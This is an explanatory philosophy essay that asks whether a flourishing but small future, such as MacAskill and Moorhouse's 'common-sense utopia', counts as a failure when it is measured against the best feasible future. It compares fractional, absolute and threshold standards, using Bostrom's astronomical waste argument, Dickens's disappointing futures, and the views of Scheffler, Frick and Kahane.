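# Is a Good Future a Failure if It Falls Far Short of the Best Possible? Standards for Judging the Long-Run Future

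## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People who want the long-run future to go well have mostly tried to prevent catastrophes such as human extinction. Some philosophers now also ask about futures in which people survive and live well, but which are far less valuable than they could have been. Whether such a future counts as a failure is partly a question in ethics, about what makes an outcome good, and partly a question in decision theory, because people can only change how likely different futures are.

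Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future of this kind, which they call common-sense utopia, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to improve the long-run future. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, roughly twelve times as many as now, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can choose among many cultures and communities, live on Earth or away from it, and do almost anything that doesn't harm someone else. Science keeps advancing without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and wild nature has recovered. Animals and any non-biological beings hardly suffer.

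By ordinary standards, this is an enormous improvement on the present. But it occupies only one star system, while a civilisation from Earth might one day influence something like ten thousand billion billion stars. On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, so common-sense utopia achieves almost none of the possible value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, suggests that the improvement from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from there to the best futures humanity could feasibly reach.

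A future can be good and still fall far short of the best possible one. In a 2026 question-and-answer session, *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that describing such a future as a tiny fraction of the best possible makes it sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

There are three standards by which to judge it. Under the fractional standard, what counts is a future's value as a share of the value of the best attainable future. Under the absolute standard, what counts is how good the future is in itself, or against a fixed baseline such as extinction or today's world, whatever else was attainable. Under the threshold standard, every future above some set level of value is a success. (That level can be a share of the best or an absolute amount, so the threshold standard can borrow its yardstick from either of the others.)

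### What "failure" can mean

Some disagreements about whether a future has failed come from the word, which has at least four meanings here.

One way an outcome can fall short is by ranking low, meaning that most of the other outcomes that might have happened were better. Rank doesn't measure how far an outcome is from the best. The last runner in a close race may finish half a second behind the winner, and a future could be better than 99% of the alternatives but have only a hundredth of the value of the best one.

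Another sense of "moral catastrophe" is a large loss compared with what was possible, which can happen without anyone doing wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase this way, explaining in a note that they mean a sufficiently large loss of value and that responsibility for it need not be widespread.

They cite Evan Williams (2015) for the phrase, which he used to mean fault. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* argues that our own society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. Fault and loss can easily occur separately. An asteroid that no one could have deflected would destroy a great deal of value, but no one would be to blame. A government that gambles recklessly with everyone's lives and gets lucky is at fault, even though nothing was lost.

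Finally, calling something a failure can mean there is reason to regret it. Regret doesn't require a mistake. In a comment on the review site BEARS about an article by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Hooker (1996) held that a person who chooses the greater of two goods can still rationally regret the lesser one. Hurka replied there that the regret should be in proportion to how good the forgone thing was. Someone who moves abroad for a better job has chosen well but may still regret leaving their old city, more so the better the city was. Likewise, the inhabitants of common-sense utopia could regret the galaxies that nobody settled, even if their ancestors had made the best choice open to them.

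The three standards differ mainly on whether a big enough loss is a failure when no one is to blame and no one living in that future would complain.

The three standards can give opposite answers about whether a future is a failure and still agree about which of two futures is better. Suppose the choice is between two certain outcomes, today's world continuing and common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia is better under all three standards. But someone who applies the fractional standard, and who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, will call both futures failures, because each achieves a share of the best possible value that rounds to zero. Someone who applies the absolute standard will call common-sense utopia a triumph. Under the threshold standard, the verdict depends on where the threshold is set. Dividing every future's value by the same maximum can't change which future is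 better, just as turning exam marks into percentages can't change who came top of the class.

### Measuring value with gambles

Claiming that one future is a tenth as valuable as another requires numbers, but there is no obvious unit for the goodness of a whole civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse get their numbers from comparisons between gambles.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* A person can choose between 30 units of some good for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 units and a 50% chance of none. If every unit adds the same amount of value, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 30. Pettigrew remarks that most people would still think it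 permissible to prefer the sure 30.

In that example, the values come first and the ranking of the gambles follows from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead start with judgements about which prospects are better, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They then assign values to the outcomes so that the better prospect always has the higher expected value. On their definition, future X is twice as good as future Y if a 50–50 gamble between X and extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. Anyone who thinks Y for certain is better than the gamble must therefore think X is less than twice as good as Y, no matter how many more people or planets X contains.

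The ratio also depends on where zero is. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, as anyone can check by converting to Fahrenheit, where the two readings are 68 and 50. For the value of futures, the zero point is extinction, by which MacAskill and Moorhouse mean that the human population falls to nothing and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They give the value 1 to a best feasible future, roughly the best that humanity could realistically hope for. (Whether these choices yield a trustworthy scale is a matter of dispute.)

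With the two ends fixed, any future between them gets its number by a search. Take a future F and imagine a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Adjust *p* until the gamble is exactly as good as F for certain. Then

v(F) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

So the value of a future is a probability. In a summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of leading to the very best kind of future and otherwise ends in extinction within a few centuries. A reader who prefers the guaranteed option values common-sense utopia above 0.1. A reader who still prefers it when the chance rises to 60% values it above 0.6.

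Futures that are worse than extinction, for instance because they are full of suffering, have negative values. A future has the value −1 if a 50–50 gamble between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

None of this works unless the underlying judgements are orderly in four ways, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in their theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
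- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse their order.

Some moral views break these rules, for example by holding that some outcomes can't be compared. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave those views aside without calling them unreasonable.

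A person can also rank a gamble higher without recommending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone might hope for the gamble because it is the more valuable prospect, but still think it wrong to choose it, perhaps because it imposes huge risks on other people. Moorhouse repeated in 2026 that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one.

If a person switches from measuring value in absolute amounts to measuring it as a share of the best possible, but keeps the same view of what is valuable, they will rank gambles and guaranteed futures as before, because every value is divided by the same maximum. The ranking can change if they start to treat the verdict of success or failure as the goal, for example by maximising the chance of clearing a threshold regardless of how far above or below it each outcome falls.

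### Best feasible, near-best and mostly-great futures

MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the chance of anything better is about one in ten thousand. They use the probabilities that someone much better informed than anyone is today would assign, though even that person couldn't foresee the results of chaotic processes. They keep the benchmark fixed because otherwise every improvement in our prospects would raise it. The best feasible future does depend on the moral view used to rank futures, so a utilitarian and a religious conservative may put quite different worlds at the top of their lists.

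Below that point, futures are defined by their share of the value of a best feasible future. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value. (The Greek *eu-* means "well", whereas Thomas More formed "utopia" from Greek words meaning "no place".) A mostly-great future has at least 50%, which makes it at least as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the 50% line because it is informative about how the future is likely to go, and that doesn't commit them to the threshold standard. They write that there is "nothing magical" about the line, and they don't treat it as a pass mark. On their scale, going from 10% to 20% of the best is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

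### Five futures and the size of what is attainable

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) worked out the physical limits on how much there is to attain. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies (Ord's calculation gives 17.5 billion, rounded because the count is uncertain), which is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. It contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 10²².

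The region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of its volume. It is also an upper limit on what ships could reach. Ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at nearly the speed of light, because volume increases with the cube of distance. Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he describes that model as well supported but unsettled.

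The table uses these numbers to lay out five futures that span the scale. Its scores assume a linear view, on which twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value.

| Future | What happens | Score on a linear view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor | 0 |
| Today's world continuing | Present conditions last as long as common-sense utopia would | Above 0, below common-sense utopia |
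| Common-sense utopia | A hundred billion happy, free people in one star system | At most about 1 in 10²² |
| A flourishing Milky Way | An ideal society fills one galaxy | About 1 in 20 billion |
| A best feasible future | People put nearly all the affectable galaxies to superb use | 1 |

MacAskill's "present-day" future is today's world continuing, counting only human lives. This restriction matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. If animals were included, this future might not score above zero.

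The score for common-sense utopia is one star system out of 10²². This is an upper limit, because on a linear view even that one system might have much better uses. The score for the Milky Way comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and assumes that the other galaxies would otherwise not be put to any extremely good use and that all galaxies are equally useful. Ord estimates the power output of the Milky Way's stars at 4 × 10³⁷ watts and that of all the stars in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶, so our galaxy's share of starlight is about one in a billion. This is larger than its share by number of galaxies, because the Milky Way is a good deal brighter than the average galaxy.

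Because value is defined in terms of gambles, a score of one in 20 billion means that a guaranteed galaxy of flourishing people is exactly as good as a gamble with one chance in 20 billion of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Scores can be very different on a bounded view, where total value cannot exceed some ceiling however many resources people use. In a worked example with made-up figures, MacAskill and Moorhouse give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8 on such a view, which is enough to make that single star system a mostly-great future.

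## The case for judging a future by its share of the best possible

Everyone in common-sense utopia is happy. If it scores almost nothing on a linear view, the main reason is that many people who could have existed never do. Anyone who calls it a failure has to think that a good thing that never happens can be as big a loss as one that somebody destroys.

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) set out to measure the value people give up by leaving space unsettled and its resources unused. Stars are shining on empty space, and nobody can recover the energy. An advanced civilisation could have used it to support people with lives worth living.

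### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, and takes it to have about 10¹³ stars. In his more ambitious estimate, people live as computer simulations. He assumes that a civilisation could get 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and that a human brain needs at most 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster. A century's delay in settling it would therefore mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, and a second's delay about 10²⁹ fewer.

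The cautious estimate excludes simulated people. If 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom also mentions Milan Ćirković's much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy productively, which no known technology comes close to doing.

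These figures are rough, and they all depend on technology that nobody has built. But even if the cautious estimate is a million times too high, the loss is still ten million lives a second.

The argument depends more on its moral assumptions than on its astronomy. Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy too, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place. He doesn't assume that pleasure is the only good, and the argument works equally well for someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty. He also thinks it holds under slightly weaker assumptions. If part of what matters is diversity, and each extra person adds less of it, the loss is still huge as long as some other significant part of the good keeps adding up with each extra life.

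Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than settling space quickly, although the argument so far seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could hope to speed up settlement only by years or decades. He defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential, and calculates that cutting it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The figure makes sense if the resources last at least a billion years and people use them at a steady rate, since ten million years is 1% of a billion.

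Bostrom is in effect comparing shares. A year of delay loses at most a billionth of what is attainable, while extinction loses all of it, even though the same assumptions put the loss from delay at ten trillion lives a second, which sounds like an emergency. This is a practical point in favour of the fractional standard, because when every loss is astronomical in absolute terms, people need the shares to see which losses are large.

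### Disappointing futures

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) argued that if the future matters because it is so big, then lasting changes to its direction matter, as extinction does, even when they fall well short of catastrophe. One such change could be a bad social norm that becomes permanent. In an emailed reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom wrote that getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best path over time.

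If good civilisations tend to drift towards the best possible future, few futures in which people survive will end up in the middle of the scale, and asking what share of the best they achieve adds little to asking whether people survive. If good civilisations don't drift this way, many futures could be good and still lose most of the possible value.

In *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020), who writes about how to do the most good, defines a disappointing future as one in which people don't go extinct and civilisation doesn't collapse or turn into a dystopia, but it never realises its potential. In the most familiar example, life continues much as it is now. The population settles at about ten billion, poverty ends, people become somewhat happier, wild animals go on suffering, and nobody moves to another planet. Dickens suspects that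 most people would predict something like this if asked about the world in a thousand years.

He gives three more general examples and names the moral premise someone must hold to see each as a great loss.

| Future | What goes wrong | What one has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| People never leave the solar system | The galaxy could have held perhaps a trillion times as many happy lives as exist today | Creating happy people is good, and each extra one counts as much as the last |
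| Animals go on suffering on a huge scale | Settlers may take wild animals with them, whose suffering could outweigh human happiness | Animals matter morally, and many of their lives are bad |
| People settle space but use it inefficiently | Most energy goes on things like heating and transport, and human bodies may not allow the greatest flourishing | Creating happy people is good, and the best future is far better than a reasonably good one |

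The case about animals needs the least controversial view of population, because almost everyone agrees that it is bad to create miserable beings.

Dickens gives an example in which humanity has a one-in-three chance each of going extinct, surviving but staying on Earth, and settling the galaxy. Someone can eliminate one of the two bad outcomes. Dickens says that eliminating the Earth-bound future would be a trillion times better than eliminating extinction, and that even lowering the probability of the Earth-bound future by one in a billion, from 33.3333333% to 33.3333332%, would be better than ending the risk of extinction.

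If the Earth-bound future has a value of 1 and the settled galaxy has a value of 10¹², removing the risk of extinction adds ⅓ × 1, or about 0.33. Lowering the chance of staying on Earth by one in a billion adds 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000.

But the result depends on Dickens's assumption, stated in a footnote, that all the probability taken from extinction goes to staying on Earth rather than settling the galaxy. This seems too pessimistic, since people who escape extinction might well go on to settle the galaxy. If the probability splits evenly between the two, removing extinction adds about ⅙ × 10¹² and removing the Earth-bound future adds about ⅓ × 10¹², only twice as much. The example therefore supports Dickens's more modest main claim, that disappointing futures and existential catastrophes matter on roughly the same scale, but it doesn't show that extinction is trivial by comparison.

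That claim also requires disappointing futures to be reasonably likely. Dickens argues that life has mostly improved through trades that benefited both sides, and that animals and people who don't yet exist have nothing to trade. If so, a civilisation could keep improving for its members without ever producing the lives that would make up most of the possible value. He puts the chance that civilisation achieves its potential at about 1 in 50. When he polled an effective altruism group on Facebook, the 12 people who answered gave disappointing futures an average probability of 39%. But on every question, the answers ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. I wouldn't put much weight on any of these numbers.

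### The argument step by step

Put simply, the case for the fractional standard goes like this:

1. A life forgone counts as much as a life lost.
2. Value adds up across lives.
3. So an unrealised good is a loss of the same size as a destroyed one.

Anyone who accepts this and thinks a big enough loss is a failure should conclude that a future can fail by achieving almost none of the good that was possible.

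If people had already settled the whole galaxy and a war then killed everyone outside one star system, nearly everyone would call that an immense catastrophe, even if the survivors lived as well as people do in common-sense utopia. Someone who applies the fractional standard thinks that never settling the galaxy would lose just as much value. An opponent will reply that the two cases differ because the war had victims.

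People already judge societies by their opportunities. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the world has grown rich enough to create a truly flourishing society and has "squandered that opportunity". A rich country that let as many children die as a medieval kingdom did would be failing, even though it did no worse than the kingdom. This example supports comparing a society with what it could have been. But because the children who die are victims, the example doesn't show that it's a loss when people never exist.

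Critics who think that outcomes can only be better or worse for particular people deny that failing to create a life is as bad as losing one. Others deny that value adds up, perhaps because they think extra people matter less when there are already many. Dickens warns that anyone who accepts either objection must also give up the usual reason for thinking that extinction matters overwhelmingly more than today's problems. A reader replied that this goes too far, since one could still care enormously about preventing a future worse than extinction.

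The loss can also be large on views that deny that value adds up. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) analyzes the loss from existential catastrophe when value depends on average welfare. If there is a vast background population, meaning beings whose lives our choices can't affect, and future people would be better off than those beings, each extra future person raises the average by a similar amount. The loss therefore grows with the number of future people, much as it does on a linear view. If the background population is small, the loss soon stops growing.

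Some critics object to ranking outcomes at all. A City Journal review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* describes philosophers who think ethics is about actions, intentions and character, and that the value of a situation matters much less. Such a philosopher could accept every number above and still not consider an empty galaxy anyone's failure.

New lives could also count in part. *Puzzles for everyone*, a reply to the philosopher Kieran Setiya's review of the same book, argues that Setiya offers a false choice between counting them in full and not counting them at all. But even if a new happy life counts for only a thousandth as much as an existing one, Bostrom's cautious estimate is still equivalent to ten billion lives a second. Common-sense utopia's share of the best possible barely changes, because almost everyone in both futures is a new person and the same discount applies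 to all of them. The discount would raise that share only if it got steeper as the number of people grew.

### Whether there can be a loss without a victim

The obvious objection is that an unrealised good wrongs nobody. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Person-Affecting or Suffering-Focused?* shows the appeal of this view with a choice between curing malaria and creating any number of happy beings. Many people would cure malaria. Without a cure, people go on suffering, whereas nobody suffers from never having existed.

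Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, defends a version of this objection based on contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so preventing their births doesn't count as a reason against extinction, though the pain, early death and trauma of people who do exist can. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, attribute the underlying idea, that nobody can have an interest in coming into existence, to T. M. Scanlon, Johann Frick and Finneron-Burns, and argue that it's mistaken. If it's right, nobody has a complaint against common-sense utopia, whether or not they live in it.

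One reply is that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone. In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People are slightly better off for two centuries, then much worse off for many centuries. But the decision changes who has children and when, so the later people would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation. As long as their lives are worth living, the decision isn't worse for any of them, yet it still seems clearly bad.

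I find this convincing against the general claim that every loss needs a victim. It doesn't go far enough to condemn common-sense utopia, though. Parfit's case is about the quality of future lives. Beckstead builds on it with a Principle of Scale, on which it is N times better to ensure a higher quality of life for N people than for one. This applies to a galaxy full of mediocre lives, but the people in common-sense utopia are already wonderfully happy, and all that's missing is more of them. (Beckstead also admits to having no argument that the principle still holds for astronomical numbers, only that there seems to be no good reason for it to fail.)

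Showing that the missing people matter requires a direct argument against neutrality. *It's Good To Create Happy People* argues that if creating a happy person can't be good, because that person would otherwise not have existed, then by the same reasoning creating a miserable person can't be bad, yet it clearly is. In Pummer's example from *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, pressing a button creates Zeke, who will have 60 years of suffering and no happiness, and it's obviously wrong to press it.

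Defenders of neutrality answer that if someone presses the button, Zeke will exist and have a complaint, while a happy person whom nobody creates never has one. This is a coherent account of who gets wronged, but Carlsmith (2021) points out an awkward consequence in *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*. If the bad in new lives counts against creating them and the good counts for nothing, then having any child carries risk with no benefit to offset it.

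Carlsmith also describes an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose creating a moderately happy person and creating a very happy person are each exactly as good as creating nobody. Then creating the very happy person should be no better than creating the moderately happy one, which hardly anyone believes. A defender of neutrality can avoid this conclusion by saying that creating someone and creating no one can't be compared. But that gives up completeness, one of the four rules needed to put futures on a numerical scale, so a future's fraction of the best may no longer be well defined.

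Carlsmith imagines a man called Wilbur who looks through the whole life Carlsmith would have, then gives up a pleasant afternoon to operate a machine that will create him. Carlsmith would be deeply grateful, and thinks he would have the same kind of reason to create somebody else. He stops short of saying that he would owe it to that person or wrong them by refusing. I think this is the most defensible form of the fractional standard, because it treats the missing lives as a great loss but leaves open whether anyone did wrong.

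In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom discusses person-affecting utilitarians, who reject all this and care mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of today's people will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

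He then argues that there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive to share in the resources of space, thanks to advances in medicine or other technology. If people can keep turning extra resources into longer and better lives without quickly hitting diminishing returns, even that small chance could be worth an astronomical amount to them. Person-affecting utilitarians would then have their own reason to regret leaving those resources unused. But they would have to weigh safety against speed, because people alive today gain nothing from a settlement that comes after they have all died.

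Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out one such trade-off for AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without such AI and could expect about 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

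On those assumptions, people with an ordinary lifespan get less than 3% of the years they could have had. So even someone who cares only about existing people can judge a future by its share of the best possible, and can find that a comfortable future falls far short. The best possible future would then mean the best one for those people, and the empty galaxies would count only if someone alive today could have used them.

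## The case for judging a future by how good it is in itself

Everyone in common-sense utopia has a wonderful life and lacks nothing. That future falls short only in the galaxies left empty, and their emptiness doesn't make anyone's life worse. For someone who holds the absolute standard, this mostly settles the question of whether such a future is a failure.

Moorhouse, who helped develop the fractional framing, gave one of the best reasons to be wary of it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he said it makes good futures sound barren, which he called a potential "missing mood". A future that scores 10⁻⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, could still contain enough joy and freedom to far exceed all the good people have achieved so far.

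If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a civilisation that filled 200,000 of them with people living as well as anyone can would score 10⁻⁵ on a linear view. The score is close to zero only because the unit is so large. An adult's height is similarly tiny when measured in light years, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but that doesn't mean the adult is short.

Moorhouse accepts the scores and argues only that we should feel differently about them. Defenders of the absolute standard go further and say that a future with so much joy in it is a success.

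### What a life is worth when more was possible

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) argues that the size of the universe doesn't make human life worthless, although people who think about it often feel that it must. A thing's intrinsic value depends on what the thing is like in itself, so its surroundings can't change that value. A pain is as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one. Kahane accepts that people value some things for their own sake partly because of how those things relate to the rest of the world, so size could matter in principle, but he sees no reason why it would.

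Kahane's argument seems to carry over to the fractional standard, even though he writes about a universe full of real stars and the standard involves a comparison with lives that don't exist. If a trillion real people elsewhere can't make a happy life in common-sense utopia less valuable, then neither can a trillion people who never came to exist.

Suppose engineers proved that no ship could ever travel faster than a tenth of the speed of light. By Ord's figures, people could then reach only a thousandth as much matter as they could at nearly the speed of light. On a linear view, the best feasible future would be about a thousand times less valuable, and common-sense utopia's score relative to that future would rise about a thousandfold, though everyone in it would live exactly as before. Under the absolute standard, its score would stay the same.

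Kahane also distinguishes value from significance, which may explain why the fractional scores seem so damning. Something is significant if it has enough value to deserve attention, and that depends on what else is in view. Someone who has just witnessed a terrible tragedy shouldn't worry about a stain on their suit, although the stain is as bad as it would be on any other day. Similarly, common-sense utopia might keep all its value and still seem hardly worth noticing next to a best feasible future.

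However, Kahane's comparison is with other valuable things that actually exist. In a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, he discusses the view that our cosmic importance depends on "what else of value is out there" and not on our size. If there is no other life in the universe, common-sense utopia contains all the value that exists, but at most one part in 10²² of the value that could have existed. Anyone who feels that this utopia is insignificant needs to explain why the second share matters more than the first.

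Defenders of the fractional standard can agree with nearly all of this. They can grant that each life in common-sense utopia is worth as much as it seems, and still object that the society missed an enormous opportunity because it could have contained many more lives.

### Judging by a baseline

In ordinary life, people usually judge an outcome by how things were before, how they would otherwise have turned out, or whether they are good enough to live with. They rarely judge it against the best possible outcome. A country where life expectancy has risen from 50 to 70 has done well, however much better the best government imaginable would have done. A patient who walks again after an accident has recovered, even if they'll never run a marathon.

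The philosopher Iddo Landau takes this approach to individual lives in *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World* (2017). He thinks many people believe their lives are meaningless because they assume that a meaningful life must include some perfection, or some rare and difficult achievement. On his own account, a life is meaningful if it has enough aspects that are valuable enough, and most imperfect lives do. (This is a threshold, but one that he sets in absolute terms.)

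If falling far short of the best possible counts as failure, then everything so far seems to have failed. Every century has used the resources of a single planet, so on a linear view every century scores roughly zero. That includes the fourteenth, when plague killed a large part of Europe's population, and it would include a century on one planet with no plague, war or poverty. Counting both as failures does not help anyone tell a good century from a bad one.

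This objection is weaker than it looks, because a verdict can apply to everything and still be true. For example, every attempt to build a perpetual-motion machine has failed. Someone who holds the fractional standard can also still rank the centuries, since the better one scores higher even if both scores are tiny. So the objection is mainly about whether the word "failure" is useful.

An ordinary, fairly happy life would count as mostly great if we measured lives the way MacAskill and Moorhouse measure futures. Suppose someone with such a life could either carry on as they are or take a coin flip between the best life they could feasibly have from now on and immediate death. Most people would surely think it better for them to carry on. On this measure, that means the rest of their ordinary life has more than half the value of the best one available, which is the share that makes a future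 mostly great.

So comparing a future with the best possible one doesn't automatically make it a failure. Common-sense utopia scores so badly because of the linear view, which means that much of the complaint that every future fails is an objection to that view.

Another argument for judging a future against a baseline is that people know what the baseline is like. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critique of another of MacAskill's proposals, argues that no theorist can work out the best future in advance, because people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life and arguing about them. The institute still accepts that some futures are much better than others. If its argument is right, we can compare a future with today's world more reliably than with a maximum that nobody can describe.

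But someone can show that a future falls far short of the best without knowing what the best is. If they can describe one feasible future a million times better than common-sense utopia, then common-sense utopia has at most a millionth of the value of the best.

### Valuing humanity without maximising a total

Anyone who doesn't want to judge the future by the number of lives in it needs another account of why extinction would be so terrible. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes two common explanations. Some philosophers appeal to the vast number of flourishing lives there could be. Others think people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity.

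In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares these explanations and favours the second. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it, which is different from wanting as much of it as possible. Someone who values a language, for example, wants people to go on speaking it but needn't want as many speakers as possible.

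Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity involves. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on this, suggests that most people, when pressed, think of humanity more as a corporate body distinct from its members than simply as all the humans who are alive. This makes it easier to see how humanity could survive in full on one planet, but harder to say whether very different descendants, spread across many galaxies, would still be humanity.

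In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from what people already care about. He asks how people would react if they knew they would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Few would be indifferent, which suggests that people care about things they will never experience. Scheffler thinks few would decide whether to be dismayed by weighing the end of all love and creativity against the end of all torture and misery. He concludes that what people value isn't simply that the best consequences come about.

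He offers these as conjectures about himself and anyone who shares his attitudes. In a note, he considers whether people do care about consequences and have concluded too hastily that the bad ones outweigh the good. He doesn't find this very plausible, but he doesn't argue against it.

Scheffler argues that people are dismayed partly because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Many of their projects would also become pointless. Cancer researchers, for example, may be decades away from a cure, and a cure is valuable mainly because it would help many people over a long time.

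Suppose the person learns instead that humanity will flourish on Earth for as long as the planet stays habitable, but will never settle another star system. Cancer research, music, politics and raising children would all still have a point. Hardly anyone would need to rethink their life, apart from people who work on space settlement. If reactions to the asteroid are evidence about what matters, these reactions are too, and they suggest that failing to settle the galaxy is a very different kind of loss from extinction.

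Scheffler developed the idea in a 2018 book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a review, set out the four kinds of reason he gives:

- Interest: many activities are worth doing only because other people will be around afterwards to continue them or benefit from them.
- Love: people care about humanity in its own right and would grieve if it ended.
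- Valuation: if humanity disappeared, so would the art, traditions and relationships that people value, and so would valuing itself.
- Reciprocity: future people depend on us for the conditions they live in, and we depend on them because much of what we do would be pointless if they never existed.

All four reasons come from attachments to things that already exist. Scheffler accepts that there are also weaker reasons that don't depend on attachment, but he denies that a thing's value alone gives people a reason to create more of it.

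This denial directly challenges the argument for the fractional standard, in which an unrealised good is as big a loss as a destroyed one. Scheffler and Frick can say that a war that empties a settled galaxy is worse than never settling it, because the war destroys things that people already value. They can say this without settling whether people who never exist can be victims.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, on whose work Scheffler draws, illustrated this kind of conservatism with numbers. Adding something worth 5 units without destroying anything raises the total value by 5, and so does adding something worth 10 while destroying something worth 5. A person who cares only about the total is indifferent between the two, but Cohen thought there was reason to regret the destruction.

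In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found a real alternative to the utilitarian account. She points out that much of what he says describes what people care about and leaves open why they should. If people love humanity because future people matter, then the reason to care is still the utilitarian one, and the number of future people becomes important again. She gives 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of that number. Lowering the wellbeing of all of them by 0.00001% would be about as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population over the next century, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ is a billion lives' worth of wellbeing.

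This is a good reply to anyone who treats people's reactions as decisive, because those reactions don't scale with numbers as large as 10¹⁶. It is a weaker reply to Frick, who claims that humanity is valuable for its own sake, whether or not anyone cares about it.

Meijers and Wolters have a related worry, that Scheffler's reasons may be trivial. They liken them to the non-moral reasons people in rich countries probably have to end global poverty, which are trivial compared with how bad poverty is. But they see one clear advantage in Scheffler's reasons, which hold even if nobody ever solves the puzzles of population ethics.

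### Which baseline, and why that one

The absolute standard is only as clear as its baseline, and there are several candidates.

| Baseline | What counts as a success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Any future better than having no successors | A bleak future that is barely better than extinction passes |
| The past or today's world | Any future better than conditions at the chosen date | Someone in 1300 would have set a much lower bar |
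| A decent life | Any future in which everyone lives at least decently | The number of people makes no difference |
| What would happen otherwise | Any future better than the one people would get by not acting | The baseline changes with the choice they face |

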